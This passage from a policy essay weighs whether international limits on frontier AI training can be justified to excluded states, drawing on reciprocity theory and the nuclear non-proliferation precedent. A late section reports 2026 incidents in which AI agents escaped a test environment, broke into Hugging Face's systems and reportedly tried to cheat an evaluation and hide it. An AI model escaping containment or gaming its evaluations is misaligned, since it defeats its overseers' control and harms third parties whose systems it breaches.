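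Groups of states have responded with demands about who should govern AI. In July 2025 the leaders of the BRICS countries, among them Brazil and Indonesia, issued a joint statement calling for AI governance centred on the United Nations, respect for each state's right to regulate AI at home, and easier access to the technology for developing countries. In January 2026 the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, whose country had been in the top tier under US chip export rules, told the World Economic Forum that Canada was working with other democracies to avoid having to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers".

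India hosted the next big summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, with access as its main theme. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said there that a handful of countries should not decide the future of AI. More than eighty countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the closing declaration. It welcomed a voluntary charter on the "democratic diffusion" of AI, meaning wider access to computing, data and models. The American diffusion rule had aimed for nearly the opposite. Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. He did not exempt American export controls, although they govern AI in other countries.

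The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the obvious place for excluded states to answer the argument that limiting the spread of advanced AI prevents catastrophe. But when the General Assembly created the Dialogue in 2025, it limited the scope to non-military uses and gave much of the agenda to building capacity and closing gaps between rich and poor countries. States can therefore raise their exclusion from the technology there more easily than the prospect of sabotage or air strikes on data centres.

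Analysts outside the two governments have criticized the assumptions behind the race. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a belief, common among American policymakers and think tanks, that whoever first builds something like human-level AI wins and can use the advantage for strategic gain. It traces American export controls partly to the idea that governments can steer AI through the supply of computing power. Because the article criticizes the pursuit of a lead, a reader who accepts that there is no race to win has an answer to Bessent and Feith, but not to MIRI's team, which also wants to stop the race.

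The governments' replies also say much less about whether people could lose control of a superintelligence than about diversion and national advantage. They concern access, status and the right to take part, so they directly address those two reasons. Loss of control is the only reason that would apply to a country with no Chinese customers, no terrorists and no wish to compete with anybody.

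## Whether the stated reasons pass the test

The best argument for binding outsiders therefore starts from loss of control. Scher and colleagues supply most of its material, although they do not set it out in steps:

1. Unrestricted development of advanced AI endangers everyone, outsiders included.
2. A limit that leaves states out would fail.
3. This limit is no stricter than it needs to be.
4. Those who impose it accept the same burden as everyone else, or a different one that they can justify.
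5. Therefore no outsider can reasonably reject it.

"Reasonably" has Forst's meaning here, so an objection counts only if it neither asks for a privilege nor imposes one side's outlook on the others. If all four premises hold, a state that refuses the limit is asking for a privilege, because it wants everyone else to run a risk for its benefit.

### Danger to everyone, and a limit without gaps

People who disagree about almost everything else want to survive, so the claim of a common danger easily satisfies reciprocity of reasons. Ryan (2026) adds in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* that a biological weapon designed with AI would threaten people whatever alliances their governments had joined. Governments disagree about how large these dangers are, but the first step of the argument requires only that outsiders share the danger.

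But a halt would harm some countries more than others. A country where many children die of treatable diseases may lose more from a ten-year delay in medical AI than Switzerland would. The government of such a country could accept that superintelligence is dangerous and still reasonably ask the rule-makers to keep the delay as short and narrow as possible.

The claim that a limit would fail if it left out some countries depends on how soon Scher and colleagues expect other developers to catch up. Their forecast is a good reason to cover countries that could soon build frontier models. It hardly applies to Tuvalu, but a company that could not train models at home might ship its chips there, and a rule against that would place almost no burden on Tuvalu.

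*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) plans for gaps in participation. It assumes that NATO's members and China sign an agreement while a few other states keep a smaller but real ability to develop frontier AI. Signatories could withdraw on four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre took to build. If Finke is right, a limit with gaps could hold for a while, and the premise should be only that it would eventually fail.

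Even if the premise is true, it shows only that the limit must apply everywhere. Ryan treats that as a reason to let more states write it, because inspectors need access to the places where the risks arise, and a rule is legitimate only if those who must comply have had some part in shaping it. If one uncooperative country could ruin the limit, the rule-makers need the cooperation of every country with large data centres.

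### Whether the limit is stricter than necessary

Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much computation makes a model dangerous. They chose a low threshold because setting it too high could be disastrous. Stauffacher would start binding duties at 10^26 to 10^27 operations, 100 to 1,000 times MIRI's ceiling of 10^24, and only for systems that have also shown abilities well beyond earlier ones. The two thresholds serve different purposes, however, because MIRI would ban everything above its ceiling, while Stauffacher would regulate what is above his.

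Time explains part of the difference. At the rate of progress Scher and colleagues assume, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^24 in a little over four years. A low ceiling leaves room for that progress. But the draft also bans research that reduces the computation training needs, so for the first few years the two measures guard against the same danger. Over the decades Scher and colleagues have in mind, the ceiling alone would stop being enough, and the draft would have to depend mostly on the research ban.

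An advocate should therefore weaken the premise and claim only that the limit is no stricter than a cautious person would choose while so much is uncertain. Outsiders could accept that claim if somebody were required to revise the limit as the uncertainty shrank.

The draft's restrictions on selling chips to non-parties fail even this weaker version of the test. They cover any chip made on a 28-nanometre process, which factories began using around 2011, or on a finer one. They would also still apply to a non-party that adopted identical limits and admitted inspectors.

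The draft is more accommodating about useful applications. Its Technical Body can make exceptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other activities it considers safe, even above 10^24 operations. But either Council member can veto an exception, so the country with the sick children would depend on the goodwill of both. If the Body had to apply published criteria, the country would have something to rely on.

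### Whether the burden is the same for everyone

A uniform cap would leave existing models in place. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that companies had trained with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025. The owners could keep running and adapting them within limits, but a country without such a model could not build one during the halt.

Who gives up more depends on the comparison. The United States and China lose most compared with where they would be without a halt, because their companies were about to build the next generation of models, but they lose least if we compare what each country has afterwards, because they keep the best models in the world. Reciprocity of content doesn't settle which comparison is right, but it does bar a government from using only the one that suits it. Developers have already released the weights of many of these models, so anyone with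 enough chips can run them. The owners of the others could even out the burden by selling access abroad on the same terms as at home.

The draft's enforcement is unequal on either comparison:

- Before a monitored training run, a laboratory must open its code and data to the Technical Body, which passes whatever it receives to the United States and China. Details of a Kenyan project could therefore reach Washington and Beijing, while no article entitles Kenya to see theirs.
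- American and Chinese officials may interview researchers in other countries, and the two governments may place auditors inside organisations that they consider high-risk.
- A short-notice inspection needs the consent of both Council members, so each can block an inspection of its own territory. No other state can.

In the draft's defence, the Council's members pay the agency's regular budget, and the United States and China would watch each other closely through their own intelligence services. This surveillance would give Kenya some assurance that neither is cheating, but only while the two remain rivals.

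The inspection rule would be easy to repair. Scher and colleagues modelled it on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a short-notice inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote against it. The state to be inspected cannot vote on this.

### Three model rules

With these corrections, the argument supports a cautious cap, provided its authors obey it and it is revised regularly. It gives less support to the arrangements around the cap, and none to some other restrictions that governments defend on safety grounds. Three simplified rules illustrate these differences.

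| Rule | Who may train frontier models | Who decides | Nearest real case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nobody | Two states | MIRI's draft |
| B | Members, under inspection | The members | A coalition of democracies, as Ryan describes it |
| C | The leading state and buyers it licenses | The leading state | American chip controls, where officials defend them as a way to stay ahead |

### Rule A: a halt for everyone

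Loss of control supports Rule A directly. The halt passes reciprocity of content, because the two states that run it stop as well, and reciprocity of reasons, because outsiders also want to survive. The objections about existing models and inspections remain, along with a further one about time.

MIRI's draft has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the halt, such as years of proven success in making AI systems safe and a single project under global supervision, but the articles include none of them. Because changes need consensus, either the United States or China could keep the halt in force after every other government had concluded that the danger had passed.

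An expiry date would reverse the burden of proof, since anyone who wanted the halt to continue would have to justify it again. But Finke points out that companies confident of the date would spend the last years preparing to race, and that everyone with an interest would know exactly when to lobby. He looked at treaties on nuclear arms, warships, biological weapons, climate and the ozone layer, and found that none lists the conditions for ending it altogether.

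Finke's own proposal combines a fixed period with a new organisation, which the signatories would create on the first day. When the period ends, the organisation would specify what would make further development safe, and the signatories would raise the computing limit in steps as developers meet those conditions. He puts accuracy above preserving sovereignty, but he warns that governments may refuse to join if a panel of experts can decide for them.

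Under this plan, outsiders would want to know who appoints the organisation, because signatories could staff it with people who share their view of the risk. They would also want to know whether it must publish its conditions for ending the halt and show how the evidence meets them. If both answers were good, the decision to end the halt would depend on reasons that any government could examine.

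### Who should run the halt

The same limit of 10^24 operations could be administered by two great powers, fifteen elected states, or a panel of scientists. The argument from extinction for a cap is equally strong in all three cases, so it cannot be the reason for choosing the two great powers. That choice needs a separate justification, and Scher and colleagues offer two.

One geopolitical reason is that a halt needs the United States and China, which would presumably not join one that others controlled. G. A. Cohen's *Incentives, Inequality, and Community* (1992) describes a similar argument, in which a kidnapper says that children should be with their parents, that he will not return this child unless the parents pay, and that they should therefore pay. A family friend could honestly give the same advice, but it justifies nothing when it comes from the kidnapper, because he makes the second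 step true.

MIRI's team is in the friend's position because its members do not control either government. They may be right that a halt requires a small Council, and Kenya might accept that advice. But if Washington gave Kenya the same reason, it would be citing its own refusal to stop on any other terms, and it would have to justify that refusal too.

A great power might be able to justify part of this arrangement. It could fairly worry that a larger council would vote to weaken the halt while rivals were still catching up. That worry supports a power to block relaxations, but not a power to tighten other countries' limits without their agreement. The draft gives the two governments both powers.

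The other justification is that a small Council can react quickly when the technology changes. However, the draft already allows temporary emergency changes without the Council, and a larger council could review them before they lapsed. The International Atomic Energy Agency's board has 35 members and meets at short notice when necessary. Speed is a reason to limit the number of seats, but states could fill those seats in rotation.

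Ryan would give the states most exposed to biological and cyber attack a central role in writing the testing standards, because many of them have weak hospitals and poorly defended infrastructure. Stauffacher would have governments negotiate the binding duties in the UN's Global Dialogue and leave regular reviews of the threshold to the UN's scientific panel on AI. The great powers would still have to agree to such arrangements, but the case for the cap would be just as good.

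If the great powers insisted on the Council anyway, an outsider could accept the limit without accepting the Council's authority to set it. Kenya could ban large training runs in its own law, admit inspectors from an agency that Washington and Beijing did not control, and still maintain that the great powers had no right to set the limit. This position is consistent because the danger is a reason for Kenya not to train, whoever tells it to stop.

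### Rule B: members continue and the rest may not

Rule B lets a club of states go on training under inspection. Ryan describes a version by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, in which independent assessors would test the most powerful models and governments could block their release. A coalition of democracies would coordinate its rules, share chips among trusted partners, keep chips from adversaries, and aim for universal membership only in the longer term.

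The risk of losing control of AI is a weak reason to let members train frontier models while barring outsiders. If inspection makes frontier training safe enough, an outsider that accepts the same inspection should be able to train too. If it does not, the members should also stop.

A defender can reply that risks add up. Suppose each inspected site has a 1 percent chance of a disaster in any year. With five sites, the chance of at least one disaster that year is about 5 percent, and with fifty it is nearly 40 percent. This is a sound reason for having few sites, and so is the danger of theft, because fewer copies are easier to guard. But neither reason explains why the present owners should keep all five sites, when states could share them or allot them by some procedure outsiders had accepted.

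Limiting membership to democracies needs its own justification. An authoritarian government is probably more likely to use AI for surveillance and repression, so the criterion fits that danger. It fits accidents less well, since an AI could also escape from a laboratory in a democracy. If the coalition left out Kenya and Brazil, which also hold elections, because they lacked chips or the right alliances, democracy would not be the real criterion. Ryan adds that a coalition claiming authority as a group of democracies weakens that claim when it excludes others from making the rules.

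Belfield comes closer to a rule that outsiders could accept, because any state could qualify for chips under his certification scheme. But a project led by the United States with its allies would do the frontier training, and agreements with adversaries would come in the plan's last phase. He argues that a joint project would be more legitimate than one run by a company or a single state, and the same reasoning seems to favour including states beyond the allies.

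Open criteria would not help most countries by themselves. Belfield thinks that by 2030 a frontier training run could use 2 × 10^29 operations, which would take tens of millions of H100-class chips, about as much electricity as a city of a million people, and hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. The right to apply would be of very little use to Tuvalu. Stauffacher warns that most nations will reject binding rules that look like the leaders "pulling up the ladder behind them", and he wants the same agreement to include funded access. That access would have to include defences for outsiders. If members' models can find weaknesses in the power grid of a country that is barred from training such models, that country needs the members' help to repair those weaknesses.

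Rule B might meet all three criteria if the members published their conditions, let an impartial body apply them, expelled any member that failed to meet them, and shared the results. Those changes would make the group more like an international laboratory than a club.

### The nuclear precedent

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a version of Rule B with a closed group of nuclear states. The United Nations' disarmament office, UNODA, publishes the full text as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. Non-nuclear states promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and must accept inspection of all their peaceful nuclear activities. Nuclear states promise not to hand over weapons or help others make them, but the treaty does not require them to accept inspections. It defines a nuclear state as one that had exploded a device before 1 January 1967. Five states meet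 this definition, and no other state can ever do so.

Non-nuclear states had a reason to accept this, because each of them would be in more danger if its neighbours armed. That reason covers the ban on new weapons. The treaty tries to make up for the inequality with promises:

- Article IV recognises every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination" and commits those that can help to do so.
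- Article V promises the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, with no charge for research. Engineers once hoped to dig canals with them. The benefit never materialised.
- Article VI obliges every party to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament. It sets no date.

Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty matters most for reciprocity. If the five nuclear-weapon states are on their way to giving up their weapons, they are asking others not to acquire any while everyone moves towards the same rule, but if they mean to keep them, they claim for themselves what they deny to others. The parties had a chance to press this question after twenty-five years, when a majority had to decide whether to extend the treaty. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. The world's stock of warheads has fallen by more than four fifths since the mid-1980s, but all five states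 still have nuclear weapons.

Stauffacher says the peaceful-use promise is widely seen in the Global South as under-delivered, and he wants any AI equivalent to be "real, funded, and early". An AI version would also be harder to write, because inspectors can usually tell a power station from a bomb factory, but MIRI's team fears any sufficiently capable system, including one built to cure diseases. Peaceful use in an AI treaty would therefore have to mean access to models below the limit.

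The nuclear treaty's procedures are more favorable to its members than those in MIRI's draft. Amending the treaty takes a majority of all the parties, including every nuclear state and every member of the atomic agency's board. An amendment binds only the parties that ratify it, so the nuclear states can block a change but cannot impose one. A party can leave on three months' notice without first surrendering its equipment. MIRI would answer that North Korea used this exit to build a bomb. That is a fair reason for stricter withdrawal terms, but not for letting two members rewrite everyone's duties.

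### India and "nuclear apartheid"

India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested a nuclear device in 1974 and five more on 11 and 13 May 1998. That autumn Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, defended the tests in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (*Foreign Affairs*, 1998). He asked why weapons that increased the security of five states would be dangerous in India's hands. If deterrence works in the West, he wrote, "by what reasoning will it not work in India?"

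This argument appeals to reciprocity of content. Singh named two arrangements that would meet that standard: universal disarmament without discrimination, or equal security for every country. He noted that India had called for a ban on nuclear testing in 1954 and proposed a phased elimination of nuclear weapons in 1988. He also noted that many non-nuclear states are protected by an ally's nuclear weapons, while southern Asia and Africa are not, so the treaty would have required India to give up more than Japan.

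The nuclear states could reply that deterrence becomes less reliable as more governments take part, because there are more rivalries and more chances of an accident. That would be an argument against an Indian bomb, but it also implies that fewer than five nuclear states would be safer still, which supports the disarmament negotiations required by Article VI. Singh noted that the International Court of Justice had declared in 1996 that states must bring those negotiations to a conclusion, and that the nuclear powers had decried the judgment.

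Singh's objection succeeds against the treaty's division of states, but it does not show that India was entitled to arm. To claim the bomb on reciprocal terms, India would have to accept that any state in similar danger may have one. Pakistan tested its own on 28 May. Singh acknowledged Pakistan's new status as a fact, but he spent much of his article complaining that China had helped Pakistan acquire the bomb. Most governments would reject a general right of threatened states to arm, and for good reason. An unjustified rule can also be remedied by every state giving up the bomb, as India had urged for several decades.

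A state that Rule B excludes could use the same argument and would face the same restriction. It could show that the members have no right to a monopoly, but that would not show that it may build a dangerous model itself.

Singh had a weaker complaint about the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which cannot enter into force until India and 43 other named states ratify it. He called the clause coercive and said it broke the rule that treaties cannot bind outsiders. The clause pressured India without obliging it to do anything, and it effectively gave India a veto. Thirty years later the treaty is still not in force. An AI halt that waited for every capable state to ratify it would respect consent far better than MIRI's draft, but it might never begin.

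### Rule C: keeping a lead

As it stands, Rule C fails reciprocity of content, because its stated reason is that one country and its allies should stay ahead. Only one side can have a lead, so the leader necessarily claims what it denies to others. A state that is behind can understand why the leader wants to stay ahead, but it has no reason of its own to help.

Two other arguments for the chip restrictions do better on this test. Any government may refuse to sell weapons to a state that threatens it, and may ask buyers not to pass them on. This permission is reciprocal because every government, including China's, can claim it. It would justify keeping chips from a military rival and asking Malaysia for reasonable safeguards against resale, but not limiting what Malaysians do with chips that never leave their own companies.

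On that reading, the American rule's exemption for recipients with headquarters in the United States needs a defence. The bureau might say that it can more easily punish an American company that diverts chips. In that case, a Malaysian company that accepted American audits and penalties should qualify too. If it could not qualify, the exemption would look like protection for American business.

Anthropic makes the more ambitious argument, that democracies should lead because they will write better rules for everyone. It at least offers outsiders a benefit, and some of them believe it. Many Taiwanese and Poles would probably rather live under rules made in Washington than in Beijing. Other outsiders do not believe the argument, and under reciprocity of reasons the leader may not assume that they do. Even those who agree would depend on the leader's goodwill, which Pettit regards as the mark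 of domination.

The leader could justify part of its advantage with a reason that outsiders share. A developer that is a year ahead can spend that year on safety, while two developers running level may feel that they cannot. But outsiders benefit only if the leader does slow down. Without a commitment to use the lead this way, they are helping to finance a race. A published commitment, with a date and an outside inspector, would give Kenya some reason to want the lead to exist.

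### When motives are mixed

Most texts that defend limits on outsiders cite both safety and advantage, and an outsider may conclude that the safety reason is a cover. India's tests raised the same suspicion. Singh denied that domestic politics played any part. Himal Southasian, a South Asian magazine, replied that India was militarily safer in 1998 than ten years earlier, because its relations with China, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka had improved. It added that the talk of fighting nuclear apartheid had nothing to do with the decision. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* attributes the tests to a new consensus among Indian leaders about security and a widespread public wish for international recognition.

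Even if Himal Southasian was right, the nuclear states still owed Singh an answer, because a government with better motives could have asked the same question. Some of India's other motives were not discreditable. It wanted other states to recognise it as an equal, which is close to what Forst thinks everyone may demand, although a bomb is a poor way to get that recognition.

The same fairness applies to the powerful. If superintelligence would kill people in Kenya, a cap protects Kenyans even if an American official supports it mainly to hold China back. But a bad motive can distort the rule by making it broader than the good reason requires, exempting the rule-maker's friends, or keeping it in force after the danger has passed.

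In 1977, the US Supreme Court considered how to treat a decision made for both lawful and unlawful reasons. A school board in Mount Healthy, Ohio, had declined to renew the contract of a teacher, Fred Doyle, partly because he had made an obscene gesture at pupils, which was a lawful reason. It had also acted because he had told a radio station about a staff memo, which was an unlawful reason because the Constitution protected his right to do so. The court held that the board could defend its decision, but had to prove that it would have made the same one without the unlawful reason.

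For AI rules, the test is whether a government would have written the same restriction if it had no lead to protect. MIRI's draft does well because it lists the loss of the American lead as a cost. Finke's proposal does less well in one detail, the four months' notice, which he chose partly so that signatories would have "enough time to stay ahead of the non-signatory". Safety could justify that if the non-signatory is reckless, but if it is as careful as the signatories, the provision protects only their position.

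Officials seldom reveal what they would have done in other circumstances, but outsiders can check how the rule treats particular cases. A government worried only about danger has no reason to refuse chips to a buyer who accepts full inspection, to exempt its own companies, or to object when an equally safe supplier in another country makes the sale. It also loses nothing by agreeing in advance to lift the restriction once inspectors confirm that the danger has passed. If it writes these commitments into the rule and lets another party enforce them, outsiders have much less need to guess at its motives.

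## Reasons that outsiders dispute or cannot check

Even rule-makers with no hidden motives could fail to persuade an outsider. The case for a halt depends on forecasts about AI systems that nobody has built. Companies and intelligence agencies hold much of the evidence. Kenya's government might think the danger is smaller than MIRI does, or it might have no way to judge.

### Estimates that differ a hundredfold

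MIRI's figure of a 10 percent chance of extinction is close to some AI researchers' estimates. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences. The median researcher gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or an equally permanent and severe loss of human power. Other researchers answered a version that named people's inability to control advanced AI as the cause, and their median was 10 percent. These numbers are rough, because the second question describes a narrower event, which cannot be more likely than the broader one. Only about 15 percent of the researchers invited took part.

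People with a record of accurate forecasting are much less worried about human extinction from AI than AI specialists are. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI specialist gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median "superforecaster", someone who had done unusually well in earlier contests, gave 0.38 percent. The two groups argued for months, but neither changed its estimate much.

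The institute then brought together eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven who were not, and reported the result in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). After eight weeks, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 percent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent. Their estimates for the next thousand years were much closer, at roughly 40 and 30 percent for some very bad outcome from AI, so much of their disagreement was about timing. The best question they found that might bring them together by 2030 was whether outside testers would find an AI able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but the answer would probably have closed only about a twentieth of the gap.

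All three exercises took place before the AI agent incidents of 2026, and experts still disagree. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, said AI developers believed the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Joelle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive who sits on the UN's scientific panel, replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful". The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, distinguished what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate, and said experts still disagree about the extrapolations.

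Bengio also chaired the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February and written with help from more than a hundred experts. Bengio and colleagues treat it as established that AI systems are improving quickly but unevenly, that criminals already use them for fraud and cyberattacks, and that models have become better at telling a test from real use. They leave open whether AI will help attackers or defenders more, and how much it would help a novice make a biological weapon. They write that existing systems lack the abilities needed for loss of control but are improving in relevant ones, and that experts disagree about how likely it is. The UK government's published procedures for the series require the reports to include where experts disagree and why.

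### Whether a sceptic is unreasonable

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls explained why careful people who argue in good faith still reach different conclusions. The evidence may be complex and conflicting, people weigh the same considerations differently, and their life experience affects their judgement. He called these the burdens of judgement, and they strongly affect any forecast about superintelligence. Eight weeks of organised argument hardly changed either group's estimates, so a government that agrees with the sceptics has not simply failed to think.

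A low risk estimate is not in itself a reason to oppose a cap. The sceptics' estimate of 0.12 percent is still 400 times the three-in-a-million limit that Arthur Compton set for the first atomic test. A government that believed the sceptics and was as cautious as Compton would support strict limits. The disagreement matters once people weigh the risk against the losses from a halt.

Suppose a ten-year halt cut the risk of catastrophe by a tenth, and that the catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people alive. The halt would save about 164 million lives on average by the worried group's estimate of the risk, and about 1 million by the sceptics' estimate. Suppose it also delayed medical AI that would have prevented one in twenty deaths of children under five. Nearly five million of these children die each year, so about 2.4 million would die because of the delay. Counting only these lives,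 the halt is right on the first estimate and wrong on the second. These assumptions are illustrative, but they show how two governments could share every value and still want opposite rules.

A sceptical government that would let every country train large models and a government that wants the halt can both meet Forst's criteria. Neither claims a privilege, and neither imposes a private creed if it argues from evidence that others can examine. The criteria therefore cannot settle which government is right. Their conflict is like the residents' dispute over when quiet hours should start, which Forst leaves to a fair procedure. Uncertainty about the danger therefore makes a Council of two even harder to defend, because the United States and China would be enforcing their own estimate on people who have an equal right to make one.

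Going ahead, however, would impose the sceptic's own estimate of the risk on its neighbours, so it is not a neutral option. The sceptic is unreasonable in Forst's sense if it demands more proof from others than it would accept from itself. A government that closes a reactor over a tiny risk of an accident, but wants proof of catastrophe before it limits AI, would have to explain the difference. So would a government that restricts Malaysian companies on suspicion but asks for certainty before it restricts its own.

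### The UN's scientific panel

States that disagree about the danger could still argue from the same evidence. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to provide it. Guterres said in *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight* (2026) that the Assembly had appointed 40 members for three years from more than 2,600 candidates. The Associated Press reported that the vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

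The members come from 37 countries. The United States, China and Germany have two each, and eight members come from Africa. Kenya, Malaysia and Tuvalu have none, although members serve in a personal capacity, not as government representatives. Bengio's co-chair is Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize-winning journalist from the Philippines.

In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly see the results companies choose to share. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. The panel also describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which need evidence to make decisions about AI but may get it too late to act.

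The panel considers the risk of biological attack by private groups poorly understood, even though AI is making biological weapons easier to develop. This partly supports one of the main reasons for limiting the spread of AI. The panel cannot assess military reasons, because the General Assembly confined it to civilian uses of AI.

*The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) notes that the panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions, and publishes no declarations of its members' interests. It adds that the panel criticises companies for assessing themselves, yet relies heavily on evidence from those companies. The paper does not claim that anyone has captured the panel. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times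 Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) alleged that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed.

Tucker and colleagues also ask whether governments can filter the findings of the UN's AI panel, as they do when they approve the climate panel's summary for policymakers line by line. The AI panel has since said that its findings need no UN approval. That protects the science but also means no government has endorsed the findings. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that such bodies must balance scientific credibility with political legitimacy or lose authority.

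The most serious criticism here is that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI obscures disagreement among its members. Its report expresses a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. A government that wants to know whether its own low estimate is defensible needs to see the range of opinion among the 40 members and the arguments at each end. The panel could publish minority views without weakening its other findings. According to the web page for its *Preliminary Report*, the next annual report will inform the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

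### What the breaches of 2026 show

The panel's first thematic brief dealt with evidence that outsiders can partly examine. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a tool that OpenAI had not designed for communication between them. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic had also disclosed breaches of three organisations during misconfigured tests of its models.

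The evidence about the Hugging Face intrusion is unusually good because it does not all come from the company responsible. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* (2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion first and that OpenAI confirmed its part five days later. According to Scientific American, Hugging Face also said that the agents reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, and that it found no sign that they had altered its public models. OpenAI, the research group METR and Redwood Research then published their own reports.

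The breach clearly supports the claim that AI agents can pursue goals that nobody gave them and get around technical controls. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* (2026) quotes the panel's brief as saying that the agents wanted to cheat on an evaluation and went to great lengths to hide it. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio says that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together outside a laboratory. Anyone who thought this could not happen should now consider it more likely.

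The breach is much weaker evidence about the chance of extinction. OpenAI contained the agents. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not take the uncertainty as a sign that AI will remain controllable either. A sceptic could reply that OpenAI's security was poor and better isolation would have stopped the agents. The panel agrees that OpenAI overlooked basic precautions, but it worries that future agents may understand safeguards well enough to plan around them. The breach alone does not show how likely that is.

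The agents belonged to an American company, so the breach is at least as good a reason to restrict the leading developers as anyone else. It does not show that the danger lies in countries without frontier models, and it counts against a rule that lets the leading state continue while restricting everyone else. OpenAI, which called the incident a "warning shot", added that many other companies' models, including open-source ones, would soon have comparable abilities. That would be a reason to extend limits to other countries, but it is a forecast by a company with an interest in whether that happens.

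People who have studied the same incident also disagree about the agents' aims. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked, not to steal the answers. An article on the website of VUB, a university in Brussels, criticises popular accounts of "AI civilisations" for treating the agents too much like people. Outsiders would need the complete logs to take a side, and OpenAI controls them.

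### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

A government may have a good reason for keeping evidence secret. Kant argued in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if one could not publicly declare the principle behind it. A government that hides its sources can still pass this test, because it can announce that it forbids large training runs to prevent a catastrophe. But announcing a principle does not show that it applies in a particular case. If the United States wanted to destroy the warehouse near Campinas, Brazil would need to know why anyone thought it contained undeclared chips.

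On 5 February 2003, the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The claim relied largely on a defector who later admitted that he had made it up. The United States had also given the International Atomic Energy Agency documents that seemed to show Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger. The agency's experts quickly recognised them as forgeries, and its director told the Council so on 7 March. The invasion of Iraq began thirteen days later. The agency had checked the documents independently and correctly, but it had no power to stop the war.

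Some reasons for secrecy are stronger than others. A company that hides its test results from competitors has a weak reason, because the government relying on those results could require the company to show them to inspectors. The reason for withholding a pathogen recipe is stronger, because publishing it would endanger the outsiders too. Claims about protecting intelligence sources are harder to judge, since a government can make the same claim to protect a spy or to hide an error.

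An independent panel can assess the general science, but it cannot inspect the warehouse or a company's unreleased model. Evaluators who work inside the companies could do more. The UN panel notes that one way to detect dishonesty in a model is to train a separate program on its internal activity, which requires access that companies rarely give. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission offers a precedent by keeping inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. It moves each inspector after at most seven years so that they do not become too close to the staff.

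OpenAI invited METR and Redwood to examine the Hugging Face incident. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), METR's review was to be brief and to answer a specific set of questions, without investigating the root cause. METR had been open about these limits. A reviewer the company chooses can still find out a lot, but Malaysia would have more reason to trust one who could choose her own questions and publish without the company's permission.

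Third-party inspectors could protect secrets while giving outsiders some control over who sees them. Under the atomic agency's safeguards, a government may reject individual inspectors. Finke argues that states accepted intrusive inspections because they strongly believed in the danger of nuclear war, so sceptical governments may resist similar inspections for AI. States outside the Council should also be able to nominate some of the inspectors for American and Chinese laboratories. dpa-AFX reports a call, which Guterres noted in September, for a new institution whose tasks would include enabling verification.

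When the government relies on secret evidence in a British court, a lawyer with security clearance, called a special advocate, can see the evidence and challenge it on behalf of the person who is not allowed to see it. After seeing it, she generally cannot discuss it with him, so she may never learn that he has an innocent explanation. The European Court of Human Rights held in 2009 that he must at least know enough about the allegations to give her useful instructions. A Brazilian engineer with clearance could challenge secret evidence about the Campinas warehouse in the same way, if Brazil knew which building the members suspected and what they thought it contained.

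Some dangerous evidence needs to stay secret only for a while. AI developers have described how a model found a flaw that had gone unnoticed in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. A company can usually publish such a finding once others have repaired the flaw. Until then, it can publish a digital fingerprint of the document that describes the finding. The fingerprint will later prove that nobody altered the document, but not that the finding was correct.

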